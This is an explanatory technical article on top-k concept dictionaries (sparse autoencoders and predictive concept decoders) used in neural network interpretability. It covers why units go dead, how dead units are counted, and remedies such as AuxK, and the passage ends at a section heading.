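# Top-k concept dictionaries: inactive units, redundant encoding and tests of causal necessity

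## How a top-k concept dictionary works

A top-k concept dictionary translates the internal state of a neural network into a short list of concepts. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, use these dictionaries mostly on large language models. A language model holds thousands of numbers for each word it processes, and few of those numbers mean anything a person could name. The dictionary re-expresses them using a large set of learned units, each meant to stand for one concept, and keeps only the k units with the highest scores. Typically, k is between 16 and a few hundred, out of thousands or millions of units.

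The resulting list is appealing because it is short enough to read, but it may be a poor guide to the model. Much of the dictionary may be unused, several units may carry the same signal, and the unit at the top of the list may have no effect on the model's output.

### Directions in an activation vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has one list of numbers per token, called the activation vector. The model that produces these vectors is called the subject model.

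An activation vector is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector, and a direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among those numbers. Concept dictionaries rely on the hypothesis that directions represent concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) expresses this hypothesis as a sum. If concept i has the direction wᵢ and is present with strength fᵢ, the activation vector is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … over all the concepts present. The paper illustrates this with word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen".

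A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, so if concepts needed such directions, d units would be enough. But the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with d. A network can use those instead if it tolerates some interference, because each active concept then also looks like a faint trace of others. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a small network that had to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent 80% of the time), it stored four as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. They named this packing superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which common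 or important features tend to get cleaner directions and rare ones can be packed together with little loss.

A dictionary has more units than the activation vector has dimensions, often many times more, in the hope that each concept packed into the vector gets its own unit. It is still a hypothesis that real models pack concepts this way. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far the results from their toy networks generalise.

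### From activation vector to code

The computation has three steps. Write x for the activation vector, with d numbers, and m for the number of units.

s = Ex + c

z = TopK(s)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder first scores each of the m units. It multiplies x by the unit's row of the matrix E, which measures how far x points in that unit's direction, and adds a fixed amount from the bias c. These scores are the pre-activations. Top-k selection then keeps the k largest pre-activations unchanged and sets the rest to zero, which gives the code z. Finally, the decoder multiplies each surviving value by that unit's output direction (a column of D), adds up the results and adds a constant vector b. The sum x̂ is the reconstruction of x.

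In this example, the input vector is x = (3, 2, 0.5), and the dictionary has five units with k = 2. All biases are zero, and each unit's encoder and decoder directions are the same.

| Unit | Direction | Pre-activation | Value in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.4 | 0 |

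The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (3, 2, 0). This omits the 0.5 in the third coordinate, so the squared error is 0.25.

Unit 4 scores 1.6, well above zero, mostly because its direction overlaps with that of unit 2. But it contributes nothing to the reconstruction because two other units scored higher. The same score could be enough on another input. A small change in score can also change the code abruptly. If unit 4 had a bias of 0.5, its score would rise to 2.1, slightly above unit 2's. The code would then hold units 1 and 4, the reconstruction would become (3, 1.26, 1.68), and the squared error would jump to about 1.94.

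### Where hard selection came from

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the method for small image datasets. For each input, it keeps the k largest hidden units and sets the rest to zero. Some earlier training methods instead penalised hidden units that were active too often across the whole dataset, which made each unit rare but did not guarantee a short code for any particular input. During training, the error signal flows back only through the units that were kept, so an input does not update the others. On handwritten digits, the units learned very local features with k = 100 and longer strokes with k = 40.

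They also proved a condition under which a single round of scoring finds the right units. Suppose x is a sum of k unit-length directions with strengths from z₁ (the largest) down to zₖ (the smallest), and let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary. Overlap can lower the score of a unit that belongs in the sum, or raise the score of one that does not, by at most kμz₁. If kμ ≤ zₖ/(2z₁), no unit outside the sum can score higher than a unit in it, so top-k selection returns the correct set. This condition is hard to meet. For sixteen equally strong concepts, it permits no overlap above 1/32, and a single pair of near-duplicate units anywhere in the dictionary pushes μ towards 1, so the guarantee no longer applies.

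A decade later Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, brought hard selection to language models at OpenAI. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a dictionary that learns to rebuild the activation vector from a sparse code. The version they started from set only negative scores to zero, an operation called ReLU, and relied on a penalty to keep the code short. Its training loss was

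‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|),

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second charges for total activation. In the five-unit example, ReLU alone would leave four units on.

The penalty shrinks every active value towards zero, because it depends on the size of each value as well as the number of units in use. It also controls the length of the list only indirectly, through the weight λ, which researchers have to tune by trial. Top-k selection fixes the length at k and drops the penalty, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Gao and colleagues subtract b from x before scoring, which amounts to a particular choice of c. With 32,768 units, their top-k dictionaries reconstructed better than ReLU ones at equal sparsity, and the advantage grew with dictionary size. Their largest dictionary had 16 million units and was trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion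 tokens. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Three later designs change the selection rule or the training loss:

- A BatchTopK dictionary, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n inputs, so that some inputs get more than k units and others fewer.
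- A JumpReLU dictionary, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a separate threshold for each unit and zeroes any pre-activation that falls below it.
- A Matryoshka dictionary, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together, each of which must reconstruct the input using only its own first units, so that early units become general and later ones specific.

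On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK activated a single unit for some inputs and more than 80 for others. A plain top-k dictionary selects k units even when the activation vector carries little information, so a concept's selection is weak evidence by itself that the concept matters.

### Rebuilding activations or predicting text

An SAE's loss rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation vector. This accuracy is easy to measure, but Gao and colleagues pointed out that it can be misleading. With unlimited units and k = 1, a dictionary could reconstruct every possible activation vector perfectly by giving each its own entry, but it would reveal no structure.

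Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, kept the top-k encoder and changed the target. Their subject model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. The encoder takes activation vectors of 4,096 numbers from layer 15 and scores 32,768 concepts, eight per dimension, of which it keeps k = 16 for each token. A second matrix M then turns the code back into a vector of 4,096 numbers:

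a′ = M · TopK(Ea + c)

This resembles an SAE, except that no term in the loss measures how closely a′ matches the original vector a. Instead, a′ goes into layer 0 of a second language model, the decoder, in place of a text token. The decoder starts as a copy of the subject model, and training changes only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter).

Training has two stages. In the first, Huang and colleagues cut passages of web text into three consecutive 16-token pieces: a prefix, a middle and a suffix. The subject model processes the prefix and the middle. The encoder converts the activations at the middle tokens into codes, and the decoder predicts each suffix token from those codes and the suffix tokens before it. The encoder and decoder train together, with the negative log-probability that the decoder assigns to the actual next token as the loss. Each middle token has its own list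 of sixteen concept entries, so each prediction can draw on up to 256 entries. In the second stage, they freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about the subject model's assumptions about a user, such as marital status or employment.

The encoder selects sixteen concepts per token without receiving the question, so it cannot tailor them to it. The decoder then answers the question using only those concepts, without access to the original activations or the concepts' names. The names come from a separate automated procedure, which collects the passages where a unit scores highest, generates a description, and tests how well the description predicts the unit's activity on new passages. A bad label therefore cannot affect the decoder's answers, and even an accurate one does not show what information the decoder took from the unit.

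The change of target had mixed results when Huang and colleagues compared their predictive encoder with SAEs trained on the same text. The encoder's concepts earned higher interpretability scores with fewer than 36 million training tokens, but SAEs with k = 50 overtook them with more data. When the researchers injected a known concept into the activations, the SAE's top sixteen units included more directly relevant ones than the encoder's did, and the researchers accepted that SAEs may still be the better dictionary for studying activations themselves. The predictive encoder was better for answering questions, where a decoder trained with a frozen SAE encoder did poorly. In the Alignment Forum post *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, one of the developers defends sparse lists because people can inspect them, not because they undo superposition.

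Neither target tests what the subject model uses. An SAE has to reconstruct whatever is large in the activation vector, whether or not the subject model uses it. A predictive concept decoder (PCD) has to pass on whatever helps a second model predict web text, which may include information the subject model encodes but never uses. Huang and colleagues tried training the decoder to match the subject model's own predictions instead of the real text, and the results were slightly worse.

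### Off, dead, necessary, sufficient

With k = 16 and 32,768 units, 32,752 units are off at any given token. Even if all units were selected equally often, each would be on for only one token in 2,048 on average, so a healthy unit is normally off on any one input.

A unit is dead if top-k selection never picks it over a stated stretch of data. Huang and colleagues use 1 million tokens and Gao and colleagues use 10 million, so a unit for a concept that appears once in 5 million tokens would usually count as dead under the first rule and alive under the second. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses windows of 10,000 training steps, or between 10 and 50 million tokens, and warns that counts within a single batch are noisy because units for rare concepts look dead. Dead units are common enough that both Huang's and Gao's teams add an auxiliary loss to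 revive them. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links dead units to activations whose mean is large relative to their spread.

An active unit may still have no effect on the output. Ablation tests this by removing the unit's contribution, or replacing it with a neutral value, and measuring the change in output. A unit is causally necessary if removing it while the rest of the system runs as usual would change the output. A unit or set of units is sufficient if keeping only that unit or set preserves the output.

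Whether a unit looks necessary can depend on whether it is deleted before or after selection. In the five-unit example, suppose that the output depends only on whether the second number of the reconstruction exceeds 0.5. Deleting unit 2 from the finished code reduces the reconstruction to (3, 0, 0), so the output flips and unit 2 looks necessary. If unit 2 is deleted before selection, unit 4 takes the free place with its value of 1.6. The reconstruction is then (3, 0.96, 1.28), so the output stays the same and unit 2 looks dispensable.

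What an ablation shows also depends on which model's output the experimenter measures. Gao and colleagues ablated single SAE units and recorded the effect on the subject model's scores for the next token. In a PCD, deleting a concept from the code can change only the decoder's answer, because the subject model runs on its original activations throughout. A concept could be necessary for the decoder's claim that Llama refuses harmful requests out of concern about legal liability, yet play no part in the refusal. To test whether the concept contributes to the refusal, an experimenter has to intervene on the activations inside Llama.

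## Why many units never fire

Under top-k selection, a unit never fires if its pre-activation is negative on every input, or if it is positive on some inputs but always lower than those of k other units. In the five-unit example, unit 5 missed the top two with a negative score, −1.4, and unit 4 missed it with a positive score, 1.6, because two other units scored higher. If the same happened on every other input, both units would be dead.

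Top-k selection keeps the k largest scores whatever their sign, so it can pick a negative one if fewer than k are positive. Gao and colleagues set negative values to zero in their code and found that this made no visible difference to training, because the k largest scores are almost always positive.

### Why a dead unit stays dead

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the loss. Write eᵢ for the encoder row of unit i and dᵢ for its decoder column. When the loss is the squared reconstruction error, the gradients on one input are

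gradient for dᵢ = −2zᵢ(x − x̂)

gradient for eᵢ = −2(dᵢ · (x − x̂))x if unit i is selected, and 0 otherwise.

If selection leaves out unit i, zᵢ is zero and so are both gradients. A unit that fires on one token in 2,000 still gets updates from that token, but a dead unit gets no update from any input. Its directions stay at their random initial values, even if a slightly different direction would match a real concept. The same applies to a PCD, because the error signal from the decoder also has to pass through the selection step.

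A dead unit can fire again only if something else changes, such as the scores of the units that outrank it or a bias that all units share.

### A shift that no input can overcome

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou investigated why the same dictionary design works well on one model and leaves most units dead on another. They found that in the worst cases most units were dead before the first training step. They had first suspected that unusual activations distorted the gradients and slowly broke the dictionary.

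At that point the biases are zero, and each encoder row w is a random direction of length one. Let μ be the average activation vector over many tokens. The pre-activation then splits into two parts:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The term w·μ is a constant shift, and w·(x − μ) is the signal, which varies with the input.

In some models, a few of the numbers in the activation vector are large and nearly constant. Suppose one stays near 1,000 on every input, while the rest of the vector varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A weight of +0.01 on the large number adds 10 to a unit's score, which is much more than the variation from the other numbers, so the score is positive on every input. A weight of −0.01 subtracts 10, so the unit never scores above zero. Only units with a weight very close to zero on that number respond to what the input contains.

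Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem with a ratio,

γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖,

where σ lists the standard deviation of each number in the activation vector and ‖ ‖ denotes the length of a vector. A high γ means that constant shifts dominate the signals.

### Deriving the death rates

If w is a random direction in a space with many dimensions, its dot product with any fixed vector is approximately normally distributed around zero. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d across units. The signal of one unit is also roughly normal across inputs, with a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d. So the shifts vary between units γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖ times as much as one unit's signal varies between inputs.

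Now suppose the experimenter tests N inputs. Each one is a chance for the signal to lift a unit with a negative shift above zero. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and let C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N). On average, one input in N produces a signal more than C standard deviations above its mean. Simon and colleagues count a unit as always negative if its shift is so low that fewer than one input would be expected to rescue it, which means a shift below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts gives

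P(always negative) = Φ(−C/γ).

The dimension d cancels, so the formula applies equally to activation vectors with 384 numbers and with 4,096.

To be selected, a unit has to clear a higher bar, because it must reach the top k of m units on at least one input. When γ is large, the units with the k largest shifts take the places on almost every input, so the bar barely moves. It sits at t_k‖μ‖/√d, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/m). A unit stays below the bar on all N inputs if its shift is less than t_k‖μ‖/√d − C‖σ‖/√d, and so

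P(never selected) = Φ(t_k − C/γ).

With γ = 5, k = 64, m = 8,192 and N = 100,000, C is about 4.26 and t_k is about 2.42. About 20% of units are then always negative (Φ(−0.85)), and about 94% are never selected (Φ(1.57)).

The 94% of units that are never selected include the 20% that are always negative, because the selection threshold is above zero. Of the 8,192 units, about 1,600 are always negative, about 6,100 are sometimes positive but always outranked, and about 480 are selected at least once. The paper uses its label for top-k deaths inconsistently. In its table of the worst layers, the label covers all units that are never selected. In its breakdown for Evo1, a model trained on genomes, the label covers only the outranked units, which make up 79% of all units, while another 17% are always negative, for a total of 96%.

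The same formulas give the following rates at other values of γ, again with k = 64 and 8,192 units:

| γ | Always negative | Never selected, in total | Units ever selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 91% | about 720 |
| 5 | 20% | 94% | about 480 |
| 8 | 30% | 97% | about 240 |
| 15 | 39% | 98% | about 130 |

As γ grows without limit, the always-negative share approaches 50%, because a random direction is equally likely to point towards the mean or away from it. The never-selected share approaches 1 − k/m, or 99.2%, and the same 64 units are then selected on every input.

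These rates describe a randomly initialised dictionary with zero biases, before training. The top-k formula also holds only when γ is above about 3. At lower values, the signal reorders the units from one input to the next, so there is no fixed cutoff. The number of test inputs matters less. At γ = 5, testing 10,000 inputs instead of a million raises the always-negative share only from 17% to 23%.

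The assumption that signals are normally distributed is a more serious limitation. In layer 29 of ESM3, a protein model, the largest signal among 100,000 inputs was typically 8 standard deviations above the mean, nearly double the 4.3 expected under a normal distribution. With signals that large, some units that the formula counts as dead are not dead. Simon and colleagues found the always-negative formula accurate where excess kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, was below about 0.3. In some layers of ESM3 and a related model, the formula overestimated the share by 5 to 15%.

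### Evidence from 454 layers

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial data, so that they could set γ directly. Each activation vector had 50 numbers and combined five of 100 known feature directions, with a constant offset added to one number. Raising the offset raised the death rate every time. Changing the spread of the data while holding the offset fixed produced the same curves, so the death rate depended on the ratio of the mean to the spread, not on the mean alone. Because the researchers controlled the offset, this is good evidence that a large mean offset kills units.

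They measured γ and the initial death rate on real activations from 454 layers across 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two measures rank all cases in the same order, was 0.82 between γ and the always-negative share and 0.89 for the never-selected share. They fitted no parameters to the data.

Layers of one model resemble each other, so the 454 layers behind these correlations are not independent tests, although the relationship also held within model families. The researchers also rescaled each activation vector to a common size before measuring γ, because rescaling multiplies all of a vector's scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Without rescaling, the correlation inside the vision model DINOv3-7B reversed to −0.61.

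Death rates after training also varied widely. With identical settings, GPT-2 ended up with almost no dead units, while 72% were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. AlphaFold3 stayed at 98% in another of the paper's experiments, so the figure depends on the training setup. Within ESM3, the rate ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

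Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries on a middle layer of the language models GPT-2, Pythia-410M and ModernBERT-Large, and for each model they could produce a dictionary with no dead units. However, these models are small by current standards, and a dictionary with few dead units after training may have started with many. For GPT-2's worst layer, 33% of the dictionary's units were dead at the start.

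### When the variation lies in few directions

A large mean is only one geometric cause. Removing the mean offset from Evo1's activations left no unit negative on every input, but 73% of units still never ranked in the top k. Training lowered this share only to about 58%.

Evo1's activation vectors have 4,096 numbers, but four directions account for 99% of their variance. To see how this can keep units from firing, suppose activations vary along only one direction. A unit's score is then its alignment with that direction multiplied by g, the input's position along it. The k units with the most positive alignment score highest whenever g is positive, and the k with the most negative alignment score highest whenever g is negative. So with k = 64, at most 128 of the 8,192 units can ever be selected.

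The same thing happens in Evo1, though less extremely. The median score variance of units that stayed alive was 2.9 times that of units that died. A moderately variable unit can still die if its score rises and falls with a stronger unit's, so variance did not decide every case. Simon and colleagues also changed the cause directly by gradually evening out the variance across directions. The share of dead units fell steadily from 73% and reached zero well before the variances were equal.

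To find other layers at risk, they used effective rank, which estimates how many directions carry the variance. If r directions carry equal variance and the rest carry none, the effective rank is r. They suggest that removing the mean will leave many dead units when the effective rank is below about 2% of the vector's dimension. In their table, the worst layer fell below 2% in eight models. After the mean was removed, five of these layers still had between 21% and 73% of their units dead, but the other three had 2.3% or less. A low effective rank therefore indicates a risk of dead units but doesn't reliably predict them.

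Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found a milder version of this problem in language models. Each layer of a language model has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. In models including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. (Wang and colleagues compute effective rank from standard deviations and Simon and colleagues from variances, which gives lower values, so the 60% and the 2% are not on the same scale.)

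Wang and colleagues then examined published dictionaries for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Only the dictionaries for attention outputs and for the MLP outputs of the last two layers had many dead units, and these activations also had the lowest effective rank. One explanation is that random initialisation points many units in directions where the activations hardly vary. Starting the units inside the high-variance directions reduced the number that died, which supports this explanation. But Wang and colleagues say the causal mechanism is unresolved and could also involve training dynamics or competition between units. Their most striking result, a fall from 87% dead to below 1% in a dictionary of a million units, also required a different optimiser, so it does not isolate the effect of initialisation.

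### Fast and slow recovery

Units that are inactive at the start of training can recover. The dictionaries that Simon and colleagues trained subtract the bias b from x before scoring, so the shift becomes w·(μ − b). The shift would disappear if training made b equal to μ. They tracked this process on artificial data with γ = 20 and found that outranked units recovered quickly and always-negative units slowly.

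The units that point towards the mean μ fire on every input and soon learn to reconstruct it. Their decoder directions have a fixed length, so they need very large values to reproduce a large mean, and this raises the threshold for entering the top k. Once they have learned the mean, their values fall and the threshold falls too. Outranked units can then enter the top k and start receiving gradients. This recovery took about 200,000 training steps, and freezing the bias made almost no difference.

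The same fall in values also creates new dead units, because some active units' scores drop below zero on every input. At γ = 20, the number of always-negative units rose by half as much as the number of outranked units fell. At γ = 30 and above, the two changes nearly cancelled out. The total number of dead units can therefore look flat while many units move from outranked to always-negative. In one layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, the outranked share fell by 79 percentage points while the always-negative share rose by 76.

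An always-negative unit depends on the bias, because its own weights receive no gradient and a lower bar does not help a score below zero. With the bias frozen, these units stayed dead throughout training. With the bias free to learn, the speed depended on γ:

- At γ of 5 or less, the bias reached about 99% of μ within 200,000 steps.
- At γ of about 20, it reached about 90% after 2 million steps.
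- At γ of 30 or more, it reached only 50 to 70% after 2 million steps, and between 75% and 90% of units were still dead.

The bias learns slowly for two reasons. First, encoder weights multiply the input, so a large constant in the input gives them large gradients. The bias is subtracted, so the constant doesn't enlarge its gradient. Second, the active units learn the mean μ before the bias does, which removes most of the error that would have driven the bias towards it. When Simon and colleagues froze everything except the bias, it reached about 99% of μ in 120,000 steps. When the units trained alongside it, it reached only 87% after a million steps.

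γ predicts how many units start dead, but not how long they stay dead. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and both began with about 98% of units dead. The mean vector has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3, so the bias must move about 160 times as far in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 98% of units were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for ESM3. Subtracting the mean before training avoids this delay.

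### Deaths that build up during training

The geometric account explains why some units are dead from the start, but not why a dictionary that starts with most of its units active loses them later. When Huang and colleagues trained their predictive concept decoder without an auxiliary loss, the number of active concepts dropped substantially over 72 million tokens, and nearly a third of the 32,768 concepts died.

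Huang and colleagues initialized their encoder with random unit-length directions and zero biases, as the formulas assume. With k = 16 and 32,768 units, t_k is about 3.3, so a γ of 5 would have left about 99% of concepts unselected at the start. The share of dead units instead grew during training to nearly a third, which does not match that prediction. They considered whether concepts with longer encoder rows were crowding out the others, since a longer row produces larger scores, but giving all rows the same length before selection did not solve the problem.

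Units can die during training for several reasons. One is a strong sparsity penalty. Simon and colleagues trained a ReLU dictionary for Stable Diffusion 3.5 with such a penalty, after removing the mean offset so that no unit was dead at the start. About 80% of the units died. A top-k dictionary has no sparsity penalty, but they note that lowering k during training can have the same result.

The optimiser can also keep units inactive. Adam, the usual choice, scales each update using running averages of past gradients. If a unit has been inactive for a long time, these averages are out of date, and the next time the unit fires it may receive a disproportionately large update that makes it inactive again.

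*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that once some units have captured the common patterns, there may be little error left for the rest to reduce. *Aligned Training* (2026) provides indirect evidence that training dynamics matter. In standard ReLU dictionaries with 4,096 units, about 20% of units were dead. Constraining how the weights could change during training brought this close to zero on the language models Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. However, the constraint could also be compensating for a geometric problem.

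Dictionary size and k matter too. Simon and colleagues found almost no dead units on GPT-2 with 8,192 units and k = 64. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues used about 2 million units and k = 32, and up to 90% died without preventive measures. Rare use does not explain this, because units selected equally often would each have fired about 150 times in the 10 million tokens that Gao and colleagues allow before counting a unit as dead. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) describes a similar pattern outside language, where dead units took much longer to come back into use in dictionaries with a lower k, especially wide ones.

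Simon and colleagues leave open why some models develop large constant activations and others do not. An experimenter therefore cannot infer γ from a model's type and has to measure it in each layer.

### What dead units cost the rest

Dead units reduce a dictionary's capacity. If 70% of a dictionary with 32,000 units is dead, only 9,600 units are left to represent everything in the activations. Gao and colleagues found that having many dead units made reconstruction substantially worse. The remaining units may also have to represent several concepts each, which would bring back the mixing that the dictionary was meant to undo.

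Simon and colleagues measured what this does to the concepts in ESM3. They took 187 known biological concepts and counted how many had at least one unit that detected them well (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.7). All of these dictionaries used k = 16:

| Dictionary size | Concepts found, standard training | Concepts found, mean removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
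| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Quadrupling the dictionary without the fix added only 12 concepts, and the smallest dictionary with the fix found more concepts than the largest standard one. This may be because the largest standard dictionary had no more live units than the smallest one. In a related ESM3 run with k = 64, only about 1,400 of 8,192 units were alive, fewer than the 2,048 in the smallest dictionary.

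It is harder to show that the surviving units become worse. In that k = 64 run, Simon and colleagues scored how closely the inputs that most strongly activate each unit resemble one another. About 1,500 units scored above zero with standard training, and about 5,000 did with the mean removed. Most of that difference could come from having more live units rather than clearer ones. The artificial data provide stronger evidence of damage, because the true directions are known. The average similarity between each true direction and its closest match in the dictionary was 0.97 with the mean removed and 0.38 with standard training, where 1 is a perfect match. So the standard dictionary had failed to learn most of the true directions, even with all of its units counted. However, this test used a γ of 40, far more severe than the 8 or so in the ESM3 layer.

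Huang and colleagues saw a similar loss in their predictive concept decoder. Without the auxiliary loss, the average interpretability score stopped improving between 36 and 72 million training tokens. A second measure, of how accurately the best single concept can identify each user attribute, such as marital status, also fell. Dead concepts tend to score poorly, which could by itself explain the stalled average. But poor concepts cannot lower a score that depends only on the best one, so the decline in the second measure means that the dictionary had lost some of its most useful concepts.

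Dead units can also distort comparisons between designs. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested several kinds of dictionary on artificial data with 16,384 known features. Matryoshka dictionaries recovered the features best overall but did worse when few units were active per input. The researchers attribute this drop to dead units rather than to a basic flaw in the nested design.

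## How inactive units are counted and revived

The number of dead units in a dictionary depends on how much data the experimenter examines. With even use, each of the predictive concept decoder's 32,768 units fires once in 2,048 tokens on average. Suppose also that firings are independent from one token to the next. The chance that a unit stays silent for T tokens is then about

e^(−T/2,048).

Each unit has a 61% chance of not firing in 1,000 tokens, so a test of that length would count about 20,000 units as dead in a dictionary that has none. The count would fall to about 250 with 10,000 tokens and almost certainly to zero with a million.

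Real dictionaries use some units far more than others. If a unit fires on a share p of tokens, it stays silent for T tokens with a probability of about e^(−pT). This gives the following chances of mistaking a live unit for a dead one:

| The unit fires once in | 1,000-token window | 1-million-token window | 10-million-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 61% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 100,000 tokens | 99% | under 0.01% | about 0 |
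| 1 million tokens | 99.9% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 10 million tokens | 99.99% | 90% | 37% |

A 1,000-token window mostly measures how often units fire. A million-token window separates common units from dead ones but still mislabels many rare units as dead. The true error rates are probably higher, because mentions of a subject cluster in the same documents, so a unit for a rare subject can go without firing for much longer than its average rate suggests.

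### How long the window has to be

A window's length in tokens is a poor measure on its own, because a unit in a larger dictionary has fewer chances to fire. A fairer measure is Tk/m, the number of times a unit would fire in T tokens if all units were used equally. Huang and colleagues use a million-token window, which gives each unit 488 expected firings. Simon and colleagues use only 100,000 held-out examples for their final counts, but with k = 64 and 8,192 units, their shorter window gives each unit more chances to fire, with 781 expected firings.

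Simon and colleagues also checked their choice of window directly and found that measured death rates levelled off by about 100,000 examples on several types of model. This supports the window for dictionaries of this size, but the result wouldn't carry over to a much larger one. In a dictionary with 2 million units and k = 32, the size Gao and colleagues used on GPT-2 small, each unit would fire fewer than two times on average in 100,000 tokens.

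Even a long window can miss units that still fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso counted dead units across a window of one million artificial samples and found more of them when the dictionary could use only 15 units per sample. When they looked more closely, they found that these units did fire occasionally, but far less often than once per window.

Rare concepts cannot explain this result by themselves. The rarest true feature in the artificial data appears about 500 times in a million samples, so a unit that reliably detected any true feature would have fired hundreds of times. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that training had settled into a poor local minimum, a solution that small changes to the weights do not improve. In a language model, nobody knows the true frequencies, so the count does not show whether a unit that fires once in 5 million tokens is detecting a rare concept or is almost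 useless.

The number of units that appear inactive depends on the choice of data as well as the amount. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained top-k dictionaries on the vectors that a medical search system uses to match questions with documents. One dictionary had 3,072 units and k = 64. To score how well people or models could interpret a unit, they needed it to fire on at least five passages and five queries from the training corpus, and strongly on at least one separate test text. On the training corpus, 2,379 units met these conditions, compared with between 1,779 and 2,336 on five other medical corpora. The remaining units were not necessarily dead, since a unit that is active on one corpus may rarely fire on another.

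### Overwriting the weights or adding a gradient

The most direct remedy for units that receive no gradient is resampling. At intervals during training, the experimenter finds these dead units and replaces their weights with new ones that point towards activations the dictionary reconstructs badly. Even then, a resampled unit may not enter the top k.

Ghost gradients revive dead units by adding a term to the loss rather than resetting the units' weights. The term measures the error of an extra reconstruction made from the dead units alone. Its gradient updates those units, so they can learn even though they contribute nothing to the dictionary's actual output.

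AuxK, the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues introduced, applies the same idea to a limited number of dead units at a time. Let z_aux hold the values of the k_aux dead units with the highest scores on this input, with zeros everywhere else. The full loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖(x − x̂) − Dz_aux‖².

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second is small when the dead units can reconstruct the residual x − x̂, the part of the activation vector that the live units did not reconstruct. Its gradient updates only the dead units, because training treats the residual as fixed. Simon and colleagues set α to 1/32. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set k_aux to half the number of dimensions and shrink the auxiliary term when fewer than k_aux units are dead, so that a few dead units don't have to reconstruct the entire residual.

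AuxK trains dead units to reconstruct the residual, but this does not necessarily raise their scores enough for them to be selected. In the five-unit example, the residual was (0, 0, 0.5). Suppose unit 3, with direction (0, 0, 1) and a score of 0.5, is the only dead unit. It reconstructs the residual exactly, so the auxiliary term is zero and gives it no gradient. But its score is still lower than those of units 1, 2 and 4, so it is not selected. It can enter the code only if their scores fall or if other inputs give it a higher score.

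AuxK often works well. Gao and colleagues combined it with an encoder that starts as the transpose of the decoder, and only 7% of the units in their 16-million-unit dictionary were dead. It worked less well on the models with the most severe geometric problems. When Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries on a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of units were dead by the end of standard training. AuxK lowered this to about 25%, where it levelled off. In their worst cases across all models, at least 75% of units stayed dead even with AuxK.

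AuxK sets negative scores to zero before it computes the extra reconstruction, so a unit whose score is negative on every input gets no gradient from AuxK either. AuxK might still have helped such units indirectly by speeding up the bias, but Simon and colleagues found no noticeable effect on how fast the bias learned the mean. Outranked units also recovered at about the same speed with and without AuxK. AuxK mainly helped by preventing more units from becoming inactive. The scores of active units fall during training and some drop below zero permanently, but the gradient from AuxK helps units stay above zero.

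This explains why AuxK helps most at moderate values of γ, the ratio of the mean's length to the spread, where many of the units that stay dead die during training. At γ of 30 or more, most always-negative units are already so when training starts, and Simon and colleagues therefore describe the benefit as diminishing. In their artificial data with γ = 40, however, AuxK still brought the number of dead units close to zero after about 800,000 steps, while the standard dictionary had not recovered after 2 million.

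### The predictive concept decoder's own loss

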